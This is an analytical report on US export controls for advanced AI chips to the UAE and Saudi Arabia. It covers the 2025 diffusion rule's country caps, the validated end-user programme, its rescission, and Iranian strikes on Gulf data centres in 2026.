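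In the best-known Saudi surveillance case, a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, in 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had taken payment to look up private information about the kingdom's critics. He had access through his job at an American company, so the Saudi government did not need a data centre in Riyadh to get the information.

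These records are a reason to be careful about who uses the chips, but they have little to do with the largest clusters. Recognising faces takes far less computing power than training a leading language model, and both Emirati systems were running before the chip controls reached the Gulf. The diffusion rule would have done little to limit this kind of surveillance, because it let a single buyer in a Tier 2 country import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, more than enough for a city's cameras. To prevent repression, BIS would have done better to bar particular police and intelligence agencies from buying any advanced chips.

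### Energy, money and the other Tier 2 countries

Most of these arguments applied in principle to every country in Tier 2, but they mattered most in places where someone could afford to build a huge cluster and find the electricity to run it, as the Gulf states could. In May 2025 the UAE unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre, so a campus with fifty times the power could hold about 1.75 million.

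American developers faced slow permits and crowded electricity grids at home. Data centres made up 4.4 per cent of US power demand in 2023, and forecasters expected that share to triple by 2028. CSIS called the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to the expansion of AI. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported fears in Washington that companies would build in the Gulf instead of the United States.

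Calling the Gulf "indispensable" seems too strong. According to a model published by two of the Just Security writers, before the war connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took an average of about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, a modest advantage. The Gulf's appeal for the very largest sites may have been greater than that average suggests, but the figures don't show that the industry had nowhere else to build.

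An Emirati fund can pay for a data centre in Texas, where American law applies and American police provide security. The fund might still want influence over the company, but the US government can address that through foreign investment review, which delayed Cerebras's share sale. Gulf capital strengthens the argument for offshoring only if the investors insist on having the chips in the Gulf.

The reasoning fits some of the other Tier 2 countries badly. Poland is a NATO ally and Switzerland has strong courts, so it's hard to imagine either government seizing an American data centre. BIS's criteria covered more than the risk of seizure, and a country could miss the low-risk list because its controls on diversion were weak. But if the main purpose had been to keep giant clusters away from unpredictable hosts, a shorter list of countries able to build them would have been enough. That list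 would have included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and BIS would have had to explain to two security partners why it had named them.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* later gave the explanation left out of official texts, describing worries in Washington about putting so much computing power in states with "ambivalent ties to the United States".

### Data centres in the Iran war

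When BIS explained the rule, it discussed theft, diversion and misuse, but not the chance that someone would blow up a data centre. Such an attack had a precedent in the Gulf, where drones hit two Saudi oil facilities in 2019 and halted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production.

In 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iran sent swarms of drones at American data centres in the Gulf, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The drones struck several sites in the UAE and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services, the largest American cloud company. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

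On 14 September the Journal reported that Amazon was still repairing the sites and had given no completion date. The next day, AWS said that it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its UAE data zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) dates the damage to the drone strikes in March.

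Cloud companies usually protect customers' data by keeping copies in several "availability zones", groups of buildings with separate power and networks. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but in Bahrain the damage spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Customers who had kept their data only in Bahrain, or only in the damaged Emirati zone, could not get it back from AWS.

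The UAE government was revising its 5-gigawatt project because of the war, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country would build smaller, hardened sites in different places instead of one campus of ten square miles. It would then be harder for drones to destroy everything at once. But dispersal would also make very large training runs, which were part of the appeal of a giant Gulf campus, more difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

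The war has not ended the industry there. In June, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026), an article in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the view at a forum that big companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Satellite images from the summer showed construction continuing at the Abu Dhabi campus. By September, though, OpenAI had still not signed a lease, according to the Journal's sources, although Emirati and American officials had presented it as the first tenant. The economics can also change easily. In Just Security's model, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if it faced a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in building costs other than computer equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year.

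A missile strike destroys computing power and perhaps data, but unlike a theft, it doesn't give the enemy a model, and a careful developer will have copies of the weights elsewhere. The risk of physical attack is therefore mainly a reason for Americans not to depend on Gulf sites for anything they can't do without. It supports the warning about foreign infrastructure in Biden's executive order better than it supports the diffusion rule's argument about theft.

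The UAE also supported the United States during the war, while Iran was attacking Emirati territory, and BIS cited that support when it relaxed the chip controls in July 2026. A government that has taken such risks is less likely to seize an American data centre or threaten to close it, so the concern that the UAE would be an unreliable host looks weaker than it did in 2024. The UAE's support is weaker evidence that Saudi Arabia would be a reliable host.

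But partnership with the US and American ownership did not protect Gulf data centres from Iranian drones, and may have attracted the attacks. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Iran targeted the data centres because they were also useful to the US military. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) links the attacks to a broader Iranian strategy of causing economic pain, which included strikes on refineries and tourist attractions. CNN's explanation fits the range of targets better, though Iran could have had both motives.

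BIS's January 2025 list of 18 low-risk destinations included South Korea and Taiwan, both well within range of a hostile neighbour's missiles, so exposure to attack would not have clearly separated the Gulf from the countries on the list.

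## The cap on chips for each country

The list of 18 low-risk partners was part of the diffusion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Biden officials said they had consulted President-elect Trump's team about the rule, according to news reports cited in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Before the rule, officials judged Gulf orders one at a time, and no regulation limited how many chips they could approve for a country. The rule limited each Tier 2 country to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, over three years.

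BIS started from a licence requirement that covered the whole world. Anyone exporting the strongest data-centre chips (3A090.a), or servers containing them, would need a licence even for Canada or Britain unless an exception applied. BIS then treated destinations in three ways:

- Buyers in the 18 partner countries could use an exception if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. For instance, they could not rent companies from outside the list enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models.
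- For D:5 countries and Macau, BIS kept its strict policy, including the presumption of denial.
- Everywhere else, which became known as Tier 2, buyers could get small orders without a licence and larger ones under a licence, up to the national cap. Approved data-centre operators had separate and much higher limits.

The partner exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it received the chips. Under the 2023 rule, an Emirati company could order H100s for a data centre in France without a licence. Under the diffusion rule, it would have needed one. The review policy was unclear because one paragraph set a presumption of approval for deliveries to France, while the next applied the cap to companies headquartered outside the partner countries.

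### A default for most of the world

About 150 of the 193 United Nations members were neither partners nor under an arms embargo, which put them in Tier 2. They included Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 European Union members, among them Poland, Austria and Greece.

In 2023 BIS had put the UAE and Saudi Arabia on a fairly short list of countries that needed licences, but in 2025 it gave them the same default treatment as most of the world. Poland and Israel lost more than the Gulf states did, because their companies had been able to buy H100s without a licence and now faced both a licence requirement and a cap. Gulf buyers already needed a licence for every chip. On paper they lost a presumption of approval that had no upper limit, but officials had been slow to approve large orders under it.

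### Whether the Gulf states met the criteria for low-risk status

BIS's two criteria for the partner list were government measures against diversion and a technology sector that would serve the common interests of the United States and its partners. BIS did not explain how each of the 18 destinations it named qualified or why the others did not, so nobody outside the government could check its judgement of the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

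The UAE could reasonably argue that it guarded against diversion. The Federal Register document of July 2026 calls it "a regional leader" in controlling trade in sensitive goods. But BIS wrote that eighteen months after setting the cap, when the administration also had military and commercial reasons to favour the country, and leading the region did not mean that the UAE's controls matched those of Denmark or Japan. The best-known safeguards in January 2025 came from a contract between Microsoft and G42 and from the conditions on Microsoft's licence. They covered particular companies and sites, whereas BIS was assessing what the government had done.

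The UAE's technology sector had a mixed record on cutting ties with China. G42 had dropped its Chinese suppliers, but the state-owned telecommunications group e& was still signing agreements with Huawei. Saudi Arabia's record looked weaker, because Huawei ran cloud data centres in Riyadh and the state oil company's venture fund had invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Saudi officials had mostly offered to cut Chinese ties if Washington asked. Much less is public about the kingdom's controls on chip diversion than about the UAE's.

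Under these criteria, it was easy to defend leaving the UAE and Saudi Arabia off the partner list, but it is harder to explain including Spain but not Portugal.

### Small orders without a licence

The White House described the small-order exception as covering "chip orders" of up to roughly 1,700 advanced processors. That could suggest a limit on each order, but the regulation set a limit of 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, whatever the number of orders or sellers. In H100s:

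26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699

BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so G42 and Core42 would have shared one allowance. The many companies owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund might also have had to share one if BIS had treated the fund as their ultimate parent.

The buyer had to certify to the seller that it was within its limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the shipment. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the seller also had to notify BIS beforehand. The chips had to go directly to their owner, so an exporter could not use the exception to sell through a distributor. This restriction would have made it harder for a reseller in Dubai to collect chips from several sellers and pass them on.

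A drafting problem may have kept the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both in D:4, out of this exception for small orders. In the same rule, BIS revised a general provision listing the exceptions exporters could use to send these chips to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries without favoured status. It added its new exception for manufacturers to that list but left out the one for small orders. Read literally, the rule therefore barred unlicensed small orders to both countries. The omission was probably a mistake, because BIS explained elsewhere in the rule that it meant to exclude only D:5 countries, Macau and companies based there.

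### The cap in chips

Larger orders needed a licence, and BIS said it would presume approval until a country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP. After that it would apply "a policy of denial", which is firmer wording than the usual presumption of denial.

The United States could raise a country's cap to up to double its original level if the country's government gave suitable security assurances. According to the White House, such arrangements would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with America's. A company could help start the process by asking for a higher cap in its licence application and naming the foreign officials to contact.

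These limits cover fewer chips as chips become more powerful. Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of roughly 36,000.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
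| Country cap if doubled | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |

The cap stayed the same for three years. A Gulf buyer that waited until 2027 to order would have got the same computing power from fewer, faster chips, while leading American developers were building ever larger clusters. But the separate limit for an approved Emirati operator would have grown eightfold between early 2025 and 2027.

BIS wrote that the cap would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". That depended on several buyers sharing it. Assuming again that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, one company with a country's entire allocation could have performed 10²⁶ operations, the level at which BIS controlled a model's weights, in about two months:

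10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 49,900) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or 59 days

A buyer with one year's small-order allowance would have needed almost five years to train a leading model. BIS intended the small-order limit to be well below what such a model required. The country cap was not well below that requirement, at least by the standards of early 2025. It would have kept a country behind the leading developers only because they were moving on to much larger training runs.

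### An order from Abu Dhabi

Suppose the rule had taken full effect in May 2025, and a month later a privately owned company in Abu Dhabi ordered 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. The company has no Chinese parent and isn't an approved data-centre operator.

1. The chips come under 3A090.a, so the worldwide licence requirement applies.
2. The partner exception does not cover the UAE.
3. The order has a TPP of 158 million, nearly six times the annual limit for small orders.
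4. The exporter applies for a licence, stating the total TPP and attaching a purchase order for the full amount.
5. Officials check how much of the UAE's cap is left. If nobody has used any of it, they start from a presumption of approval.

The licence would use a fifth of the cap and leave room for about 39,900 more H100s. An order for 10,000 B200s instead would have used 46 per cent of the cap.

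Suppose a second Emirati company then applies for 45,000 H100s, more than remain under the cap. BIS did not explain how it would treat an order that crossed the limit, but the exporter could presumably reduce it to fit. The rule also did not rank buyers within a country, so the allocation would have gone to whoever got licences first. Abu Dhabi could not formally reserve a share for a university or a hospital.

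Chips counted towards a country's cap when BIS licensed them, not when they arrived, so a speculative application could have tied up part of the cap for years. To try to stop companies from reserving part of a cap this way, BIS required the purchase order to be for actual sales, although the order could be conditional on the licence. Licences would also generally last one year instead of the usual four.

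### The cap and what Gulf buyers wanted

CSIS reported that the three data centres G42 was building for Microsoft would have room for about 80,000 to 90,000 H100s, which is the most useful public figure for Gulf demand at the time. That many chips would total between 1.27 and 1.42 billion TPP, 60 to 80 per cent above the cap but within a doubled cap. Microsoft could also have put chips there outside the cap if it had become an approved operator.

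The best-documented Saudi order, KAUST's 2,800 GH200s, was far smaller. At the H100's TPP:

2,800 × 15,832 ≈ 44 million

This was about 6 per cent of Saudi Arabia's cap, so the cap would hardly have affected a research university, even one with a large supercomputer. If BIS had treated the university as its own parent and corrected the drafting problem, KAUST could even have taken delivery over two calendar years without a licence.

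In May 2025 the Trump administration reached an agreement that would let the UAE buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. If all were B200s, they would total 18 billion TPP, nearly 23 times the cap.

### What counted against the cap

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains which chips count against a country's cap. In its example, a company called ABC is not an approved operator, so any chips it receives under a licence count against the host country's cap. If ABC later becomes a National VEU, it gets its own allocation in that country and its new chips no longer count against the cap. Chips for Universal VEUs, the approved operators from partner countries, do not count either.

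| Chips for use in the UAE | Counted against its cap? |
|---|---|
| Licensed chips for a company without VEU status | Yes |
| Chips for either kind of VEU | No |
| Small orders under the exception | No |
| Chips that a private company assembles or stores under the manufacturing exception | No |
| Weaker data-centre chips (3A090.b) | No |
| Chips exported before 2025 | No |

BIS also described the cap as a limit on the number of chips installed in a country at any one time. A country could therefore import more chips as existing ones broke, went missing or were resold abroad. This made accurate records important, because an operator that reported 500 chips as scrapped would have freed space for 500 more, and smuggled chips could have dropped out of the count in the same way.

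Official documents gave slightly different starting dates for counting chips toward the cap. The explanation of the rule counted exports from its effective date, 13 January, while the public information page used 1 January. The regulation counted chips "licensed" from 2025 onwards and excluded those exported before 2025. None made clear how to treat chips that officials had licensed for Microsoft in 2024 but that shipped in 2025.

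The regulation was unclear about how the cap applied to American companies without VEU status. It set a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in the United States, but also applied the cap to every delivery "to or within" a Tier 2 country. Both provisions covered Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. BIS explained the cap as applying to companies headquartered outside the partner countries, which suggests that Microsoft could still have got licences after the UAE reached its limit. Yet under BIS's published answers, Microsoft's licensed chips would have counted towards that limit, so an American company could have used up the UAE's cap and left Emirati companies facing a policy of denial.

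BIS created an online dashboard of each country's allocation and the TPP licensed so far, so that exporters could see how much remained. The public information page lists its last update as 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, which was too early to show much about demand in the Gulf.

### One number for very different countries

The uniform cap was generous to the Gulf relative to its population. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got the same cap as the UAE, with about 11 million. Measured in H100s, the cap came to around 35 per million people in India and 4,500 per million in the UAE.

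The cap did not vary with a country's wealth, and it would have held back only a few countries. Most Tier 2 countries had neither the money nor the electricity for 50,000 H100s and would probably never have reached their limit. The UAE had both, and data centres already under construction there would have exceeded the cap.

The cap also did not vary with how closely a country was allied with the United States. Poland, a NATO ally, had the same starting allocation as the UAE. Kharon reported that BIS itself later complained that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American partners and allies protested the rule.

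The Biden administration replied that the cap was only a default. The White House argued in its fact sheet that the "overwhelming majority" of orders were small enough to need no licence, and that this would speed up sales to universities and hospitals. Governments could double their caps, and companies that met strict security standards could get many more chips. BIS wanted the cap to push companies towards those standards, and it published a figure covering three years so that industry could plan.

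The uniform cap makes fairly good sense for the Gulf. Officials had slowed large orders in 2024 without being able to say what "large" meant, and the cap gave buyers a published figure. Uniformity also meant that BIS did not have to rank 150 countries in public. The cap makes less sense for Poland or Switzerland, whose companies had not needed a licence before and were not the main reason for worrying about large clusters.

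The cap did little to limit the total number of chips abroad, since 49,900 H100s for each of 150 countries comes to about 7.5 million. It also didn't limit how many chips one Gulf company could own, because BIS counted them by destination. G42 could have applied for chips in Oman or Kenya after the UAE's allocation ran out. The cap still served BIS's purpose of keeping the biggest clusters in low-risk places, because spreading chips across borders makes a very large training run harder.

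No one knows how flexible the cap would have been in practice. When BIS published the rule, the list of countries with a higher allocation was empty, even though the United States and the UAE had agreed to cooperate on AI four months earlier. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), which reproduces the regulation as of late July 2025, still lists no countries.

### How the cap ended

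BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply and invited comments until the same day. It said in its published answers that companies could use the new exceptions as soon as the rule came out, four months before they had to comply. However, the drafting problem left it doubtful whether anyone could use the small-order exception for the Gulf.

On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". At the same time it issued new guidance on diversion, Chinese chips and the use of American chips to train AI models (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). But an agency cannot remove a regulation with a press release. GAO later noted that Commerce had "announced" a rescission in one version of the announcement and "initiated" one in the other.

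The cap therefore remained in the Code of Federal Regulations while officials ignored it. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Even at the TPP of the less powerful B200, each approval came to 1.26 billion, about 60 per cent above the cap for the whole country. Under the regulation as written, officials should have applied a policy of denial to at least part of both orders, unless the companies had VEU status or their governments had secured higher caps.

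That month Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether the May announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress review and reject new regulations. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. On 12 May 2026 GAO disagreed, because Commerce had suspended the export rule's requirements for everyone instead of setting priorities among cases. Commerce should therefore have sent the announcement to Congress before it took effect. GAO did not apply the same reasoning to the planned rescission, which Commerce had not yet carried out.

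The law firm Pillsbury said Commerce had not submitted the announcement to Congress, and advised exporters that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so it could in theory bring one later against a company that relied on the announcement. The risk was greatest for sales to places such as Poland, where the regulation required a licence but BIS did not enforce the requirement. Exporters to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences in practice, and a licensed sale was fairly safe even if officials had approved more than the cap allowed.

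The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to formally rescind the diffusion rule on 26 February 2026, when it sent a final rule to the White House for review, but it withdrew that rule about two weeks later. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation, reported both steps but could not explain the withdrawal. The rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. BIS wrote in that rule that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced".

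US officials are not known to have refused any Emirati or Saudi order because of the cap, and the licence requirement that applied to those buyers throughout came from the 2023 rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule: the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips, which had already covered shipments to the Gulf since 2023, and the manufacturing exception. Under the exception's original terms, a private company in Dubai, even one headquartered there, can assemble or store controlled chips without a licence. Alat, the electronics company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, cannot, because the exception excludes companies controlled by a foreign government.

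## Approved data-centre operators and what they could build

The cap did not apply to validated end users (VEUs), companies that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment if they meet certain conditions. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024, three months before it announced the cap. The diffusion rule then made VEU status the main way to build very large data centres in the Gulf.

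### The October 2024 programme

BIS already ran a VEU programme for companies in China and India, including the Chinese memory-chip factories of Samsung and SK hynix. The new rule (Federal Register, 2024) extended it to data centres in any country where exporters needed a licence for the strongest AI chips, except countries under a US arms embargo. The UAE and Saudi Arabia therefore qualified. France and Malaysia were left out only because data centres there could buy the chips without a licence.

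The administration encouraged people to see the rule as an opening to the Gulf. A US official said the most likely applicants were in places that needed licences, such as the Middle East, according to Reuters' *US sets new rule that could spur AI chips* (2024). The rule came four months after the first reports that officials were slowing large Gulf orders.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) explains that once an operator had met strict security standards, its suppliers no longer had to apply for licences repeatedly. Approval also covered other licensed goods that a data centre needed, except military items and goods controlled for missile or crime-control reasons.

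With an ordinary export licence the seller applies, but a data centre could apply for VEU status itself. It had to tell BIS about:

- its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures
- its relationships with governments, armed forces and companies on the Entity List
- its current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional reason prevented it
- its physical security, its cybersecurity and its rules on staff access
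- how much computing each intended use required
- its plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of the data centre.

G42 would have had a lot to write about the first two, given its state links and its past Chinese partners.

A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments decided on applications. The same departments reviewed licences, so officials who had doubts about the Gulf still had a say. An approved operator had to let American officials inspect its site, and had to report twice a year on its chips, its customers and how those customers used the computing. A company that failed to win approval could still buy chips under ordinary licences.

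BIS was less clear about what the host government had to do. Its explanation of the rule said that an applicant's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State departments and give assurances about the safe use of the technology. The press release said only that approval "may include" such assurances. Under the regulation, the committee had to consider the country's export controls and its support for international control agreements. An Emirati company would have been wise to assume its government had to take part. Its government's involvement would have filled a gap in the arrangement between Microsoft and G42, which bound the two companies but reportedly did not rest on a direct agreement between their governments.

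The October rule set no limit on how many chips an approved data centre could receive. BIS would list the permitted goods and any conditions in its approval letter. It expected only about ten applications to the programme. Companies had a reason to wait, because BIS said it was still writing further rules, and *Commerce Considering Country Specific Chip Export Caps*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, relayed a Bloomberg report that national caps might follow.

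### Universal and National status

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security split the programme in two. Universal VEU status was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries. A single approval let such a company build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Its limits were shares of all the advanced AI computing power that it owned, together with its parents and subsidiaries:

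- at most 25 per cent outside the United States and the partner countries
- at most 7 per cent in any one country outside that group
- for American companies only, at most 50 per cent outside the United States.

Under the second limit, a company needed to own more than 13 H100s elsewhere for every one it installed in the UAE. As a Universal VEU, Microsoft would have needed the equivalent of 1.1 to 1.3 million H100s worldwide to fill the three centres that G42 was building for it, which together could hold 80,000 to 90,000.

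National VEU status was open to companies from anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, but each approval covered only one country. It was the only kind available to a Gulf-owned company. Its limit was a fixed amount of computing that rose over time:

| Period | Limit per company in each country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
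| April to June 2025 | 950 million | 60,000 |
| July to September 2025 | 1.27 billion | 80,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 1.90 billion | 120,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 2.69 billion | 170,000 |
| July to September 2026 | 3.48 billion | 220,000 |
| October to December 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS's exact figures are all multiples of 15,825, which is almost the TPP of one H100, so officials evidently planned the schedule in H100s. They tried to keep each limit about 12 months behind the cluster size they expected the most advanced models to need. Like the cap, each figure limits the chips installed at one time.

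In early 2025 an approved company's limit was lower than the UAE's three-year cap of about 50,000 H100s. It passed the cap in the second quarter and would have reached 320,000 H100s by 2027, more than six times the cap. The limit applied separately in each country, so if BIS had approved G42 in both the UAE and Kenya, G42 could have installed that many in each.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its published answers that the chips' owner had to apply for VEU status, even if other companies owned the data centre, guarded it or used the chips. Those companies might have to give written assurances. If a different company operated the chips, it needed VEU status too, and the operator of a Universal VEU's chips needed Universal status. Microsoft could therefore have put its chips in a building owned by G42, but it could not have let G42 operate them under Microsoft's Universal approval.

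### What an operator had to promise

Both kinds of VEU had to accept many conditions, most of them designed to keep China and other D:5 countries from getting chips, models or influence.

| Area | What the operator had to do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Show that nobody in a D:5 country could control or influence it | Keep an approved company independent of China |
| Investment | Follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology, along with its parents and subsidiaries | Reduce shared financial interests |
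| Site and data security (deferred) | Meet FedRAMP High, guard the site, detect tampering and have procedures against seizure | Protect chips and data |
| AI security (deferred) | Keep the most advanced model weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave | Prevent theft of models |
| Supply chain | Stop depending on Chinese AI chips, advanced networking equipment and telecoms equipment that the US government considers a security risk | Prevent spying and sabotage |
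| Personnel (deferred) | Vet everyone with access and exclude former employees of D:5 governments and armed forces | Reduce the risk from insiders |
| Reporting | Account for its chips twice a year, keep records for five years and admit inspectors | Detect missing chips |
| Customers | Refuse certain training work, and all work for D:5 armed forces and intelligence agencies | Limit remote access |

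FedRAMP is the US government's security programme for the cloud services it buys, and High is its strictest level. An independent assessor had to confirm each year that the operator met the standard.

BIS deferred the conditions on site and data security, AI security, and personnel until 15 January 2026, but applicants had to promise to meet them by then. Some were expensive or slow to meet, such as having no windows in server rooms, so it was reasonable to allow time. But a Gulf operator approved in mid-2025 could have received tens of thousands of chips before it had to meet the strictest standards, and it would have been very hard to get those chips back.

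The AI security conditions were strict. If someone could copy a model's weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to replace open access with a narrow interface that it had thoroughly checked. For a one-terabyte model:

8 trillion bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 500,000 bits per second

That is half a megabit per second, far slower than ordinary home broadband, so the condition would have covered almost any useful link to the weights.

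The requirement for procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips" responded to a concern about the Gulf that BIS had not discussed in its reasons for the rule. A company's procedures could help prevent theft, but they could hardly have stopped the Emirati police from entering a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

BIS became more lenient about Chinese equipment. In October 2024 it asked applicants how they would keep out all equipment of Chinese origin. By January 2025 it asked only about the kinds listed in the table, so a Gulf operator could have kept Chinese batteries or air conditioners. This was more realistic for countries that trade heavily with China, and it still excluded the Huawei equipment that had worried American officials.

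The investment condition would have covered G42's parents and subsidiaries, but apparently not sister companies such as Lunate, which had taken over G42's Chinese investments. Sheikh Tahnoon could have chaired an approved G42 while overseeing another company that still invested in China.

Operators also had to respect human rights and prevent customers from using the chips for censorship or "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". The rule would have given BIS grounds to act if an approved company had rented chips to an Emirati or Saudi agency that tracked dissidents. But governments usually make their own surveillance legal, so BIS would have had to decide what counted as arbitrary.

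### Training and Chinese customers

Neither kind of VEU could train the most advanced models in a Tier 2 country without BIS's permission. An American company could have run its best model in Abu Dhabi for customers across the region, but it would have needed permission to train the next one there. The restriction applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless they were no more capable than the best open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

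Approved operators would have had enough chips to break this restriction quickly. At 40 per cent of peak speed, as assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and 320,000 could do so in nine. The chip limits slowed the race to build the largest clusters, but the restriction on training relied on the operator's promise and on American inspections. An inspector who visited twice a year could easily have missed a nine-day training run, although the operator would also have had to keep the run out of its records.

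The conditions on Chinese customers were loose. An approved operator could have rented them chips to run finished models and, as the training condition was worded, to train all but the most advanced models. Microsoft's 2024 licence for the UAE was reportedly stricter, because it barred training any model for people from D:5 countries.

Under the diffusion rule, BIS could have added conditions when it approved a National VEU. It could not have done so when it first approved a Universal VEU, but it could have set extra terms when that company entered a new country. Unless BIS had used these powers, a Chinese developer might have found it easier to rent chips in Abu Dhabi under the rule than under the licence the rule was meant to improve on.

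### Three builders in Abu Dhabi

Suppose the rule had stayed in force and three companies wanted to build the largest AI data centres they could in Abu Dhabi. The first is an American cloud company that owns the equivalent of 1 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025 and 3 million in 2027. These totals are assumptions to keep the arithmetic simple. The second is G42, with National VEU status, and the third is an Emirati company without VEU status.

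| Builder | Most H100s at the end of 2025 | Most H100s in 2027 | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | 70,000 | 210,000 | 7 per cent of its own computing |
| G42 | 100,000 | 320,000 | National VEU schedule |
| Company without VEU status | 49,900, shared with similar buyers | Still 49,900 in total | Country cap |

By 2027 the three operators could have had about 580,000 H100s in total, more than eleven times the cap. A second American cloud company or another approved Emirati company would have raised the total further, because BIS set no limit on the number of approved operators in a country.

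BIS kept these companies' chips outside the cap because it wanted the cap to limit diversion by unapproved buyers and encourage them to seek approval. If approved operators' chips had counted towards the cap, one large American data centre could have used up the UAE's share. G42 would also have had little reason to pay for FedRAMP High security, since this would not have brought it more chips.

The main limit on computing in the UAE would therefore have been the number of companies that BIS approved. Decisions on the largest projects went back to the officials who had been slow to decide on large orders in 2024, even though the cap looked like a clear rule.

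If BIS had approved it, a data-centre company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund could have had 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027, the same schedule as G42. Without approval, it would have had to share the kingdom's cap of 49,900 with every other unapproved Saudi buyer.

State ownership did not disqualify such a company, because the ownership test concerned influence from D:5 countries. But the investment condition also applied to parent companies, so the whole fund would have had to follow American limits on investing in Chinese technology. That could have been a heavier burden for a sovereign wealth fund than anything BIS required inside the data centre.

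A National VEU also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington. Under one part of the rule, officials "may" seek government assurances, but the conditions required such an arrangement. The UAE had reached an agreement on AI cooperation with the United States in September 2024, though BIS never said whether it would have met the requirement.

### Whether the rule favoured American cloud companies

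Gulf companies had good reason to complain about the application process. BIS said it would, as appropriate, decide complete applications for Universal status within 30 days, but it gave no deadline for National status. An American company needed one approval for most of the world, while G42 needed a separate one for each country. Unlike Universal VEUs, G42 also had to give BIS lists of its customers and show how it could prove its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

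American companies could also offer better models because they, unlike G42, could keep the most advanced American model weights in Abu Dhabi. A customer in Dubai who wanted the latest American model on a local server would have had to use an American or allied operator.

The 7 per cent limit applied only to Universal VEUs, so an American company that wanted an unusually large site in the UAE could have applied for National status there instead, though it would have had to give up the convenience of a single worldwide approval.

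The chip limits themselves did not favour American companies. An American company with Universal VEU status would have needed 4.6 million H100 equivalents worldwide to match G42's 2027 limit. Only American companies had to keep half their computing in the United States. A French or Japanese competitor could have put all of its computing in other partner countries.

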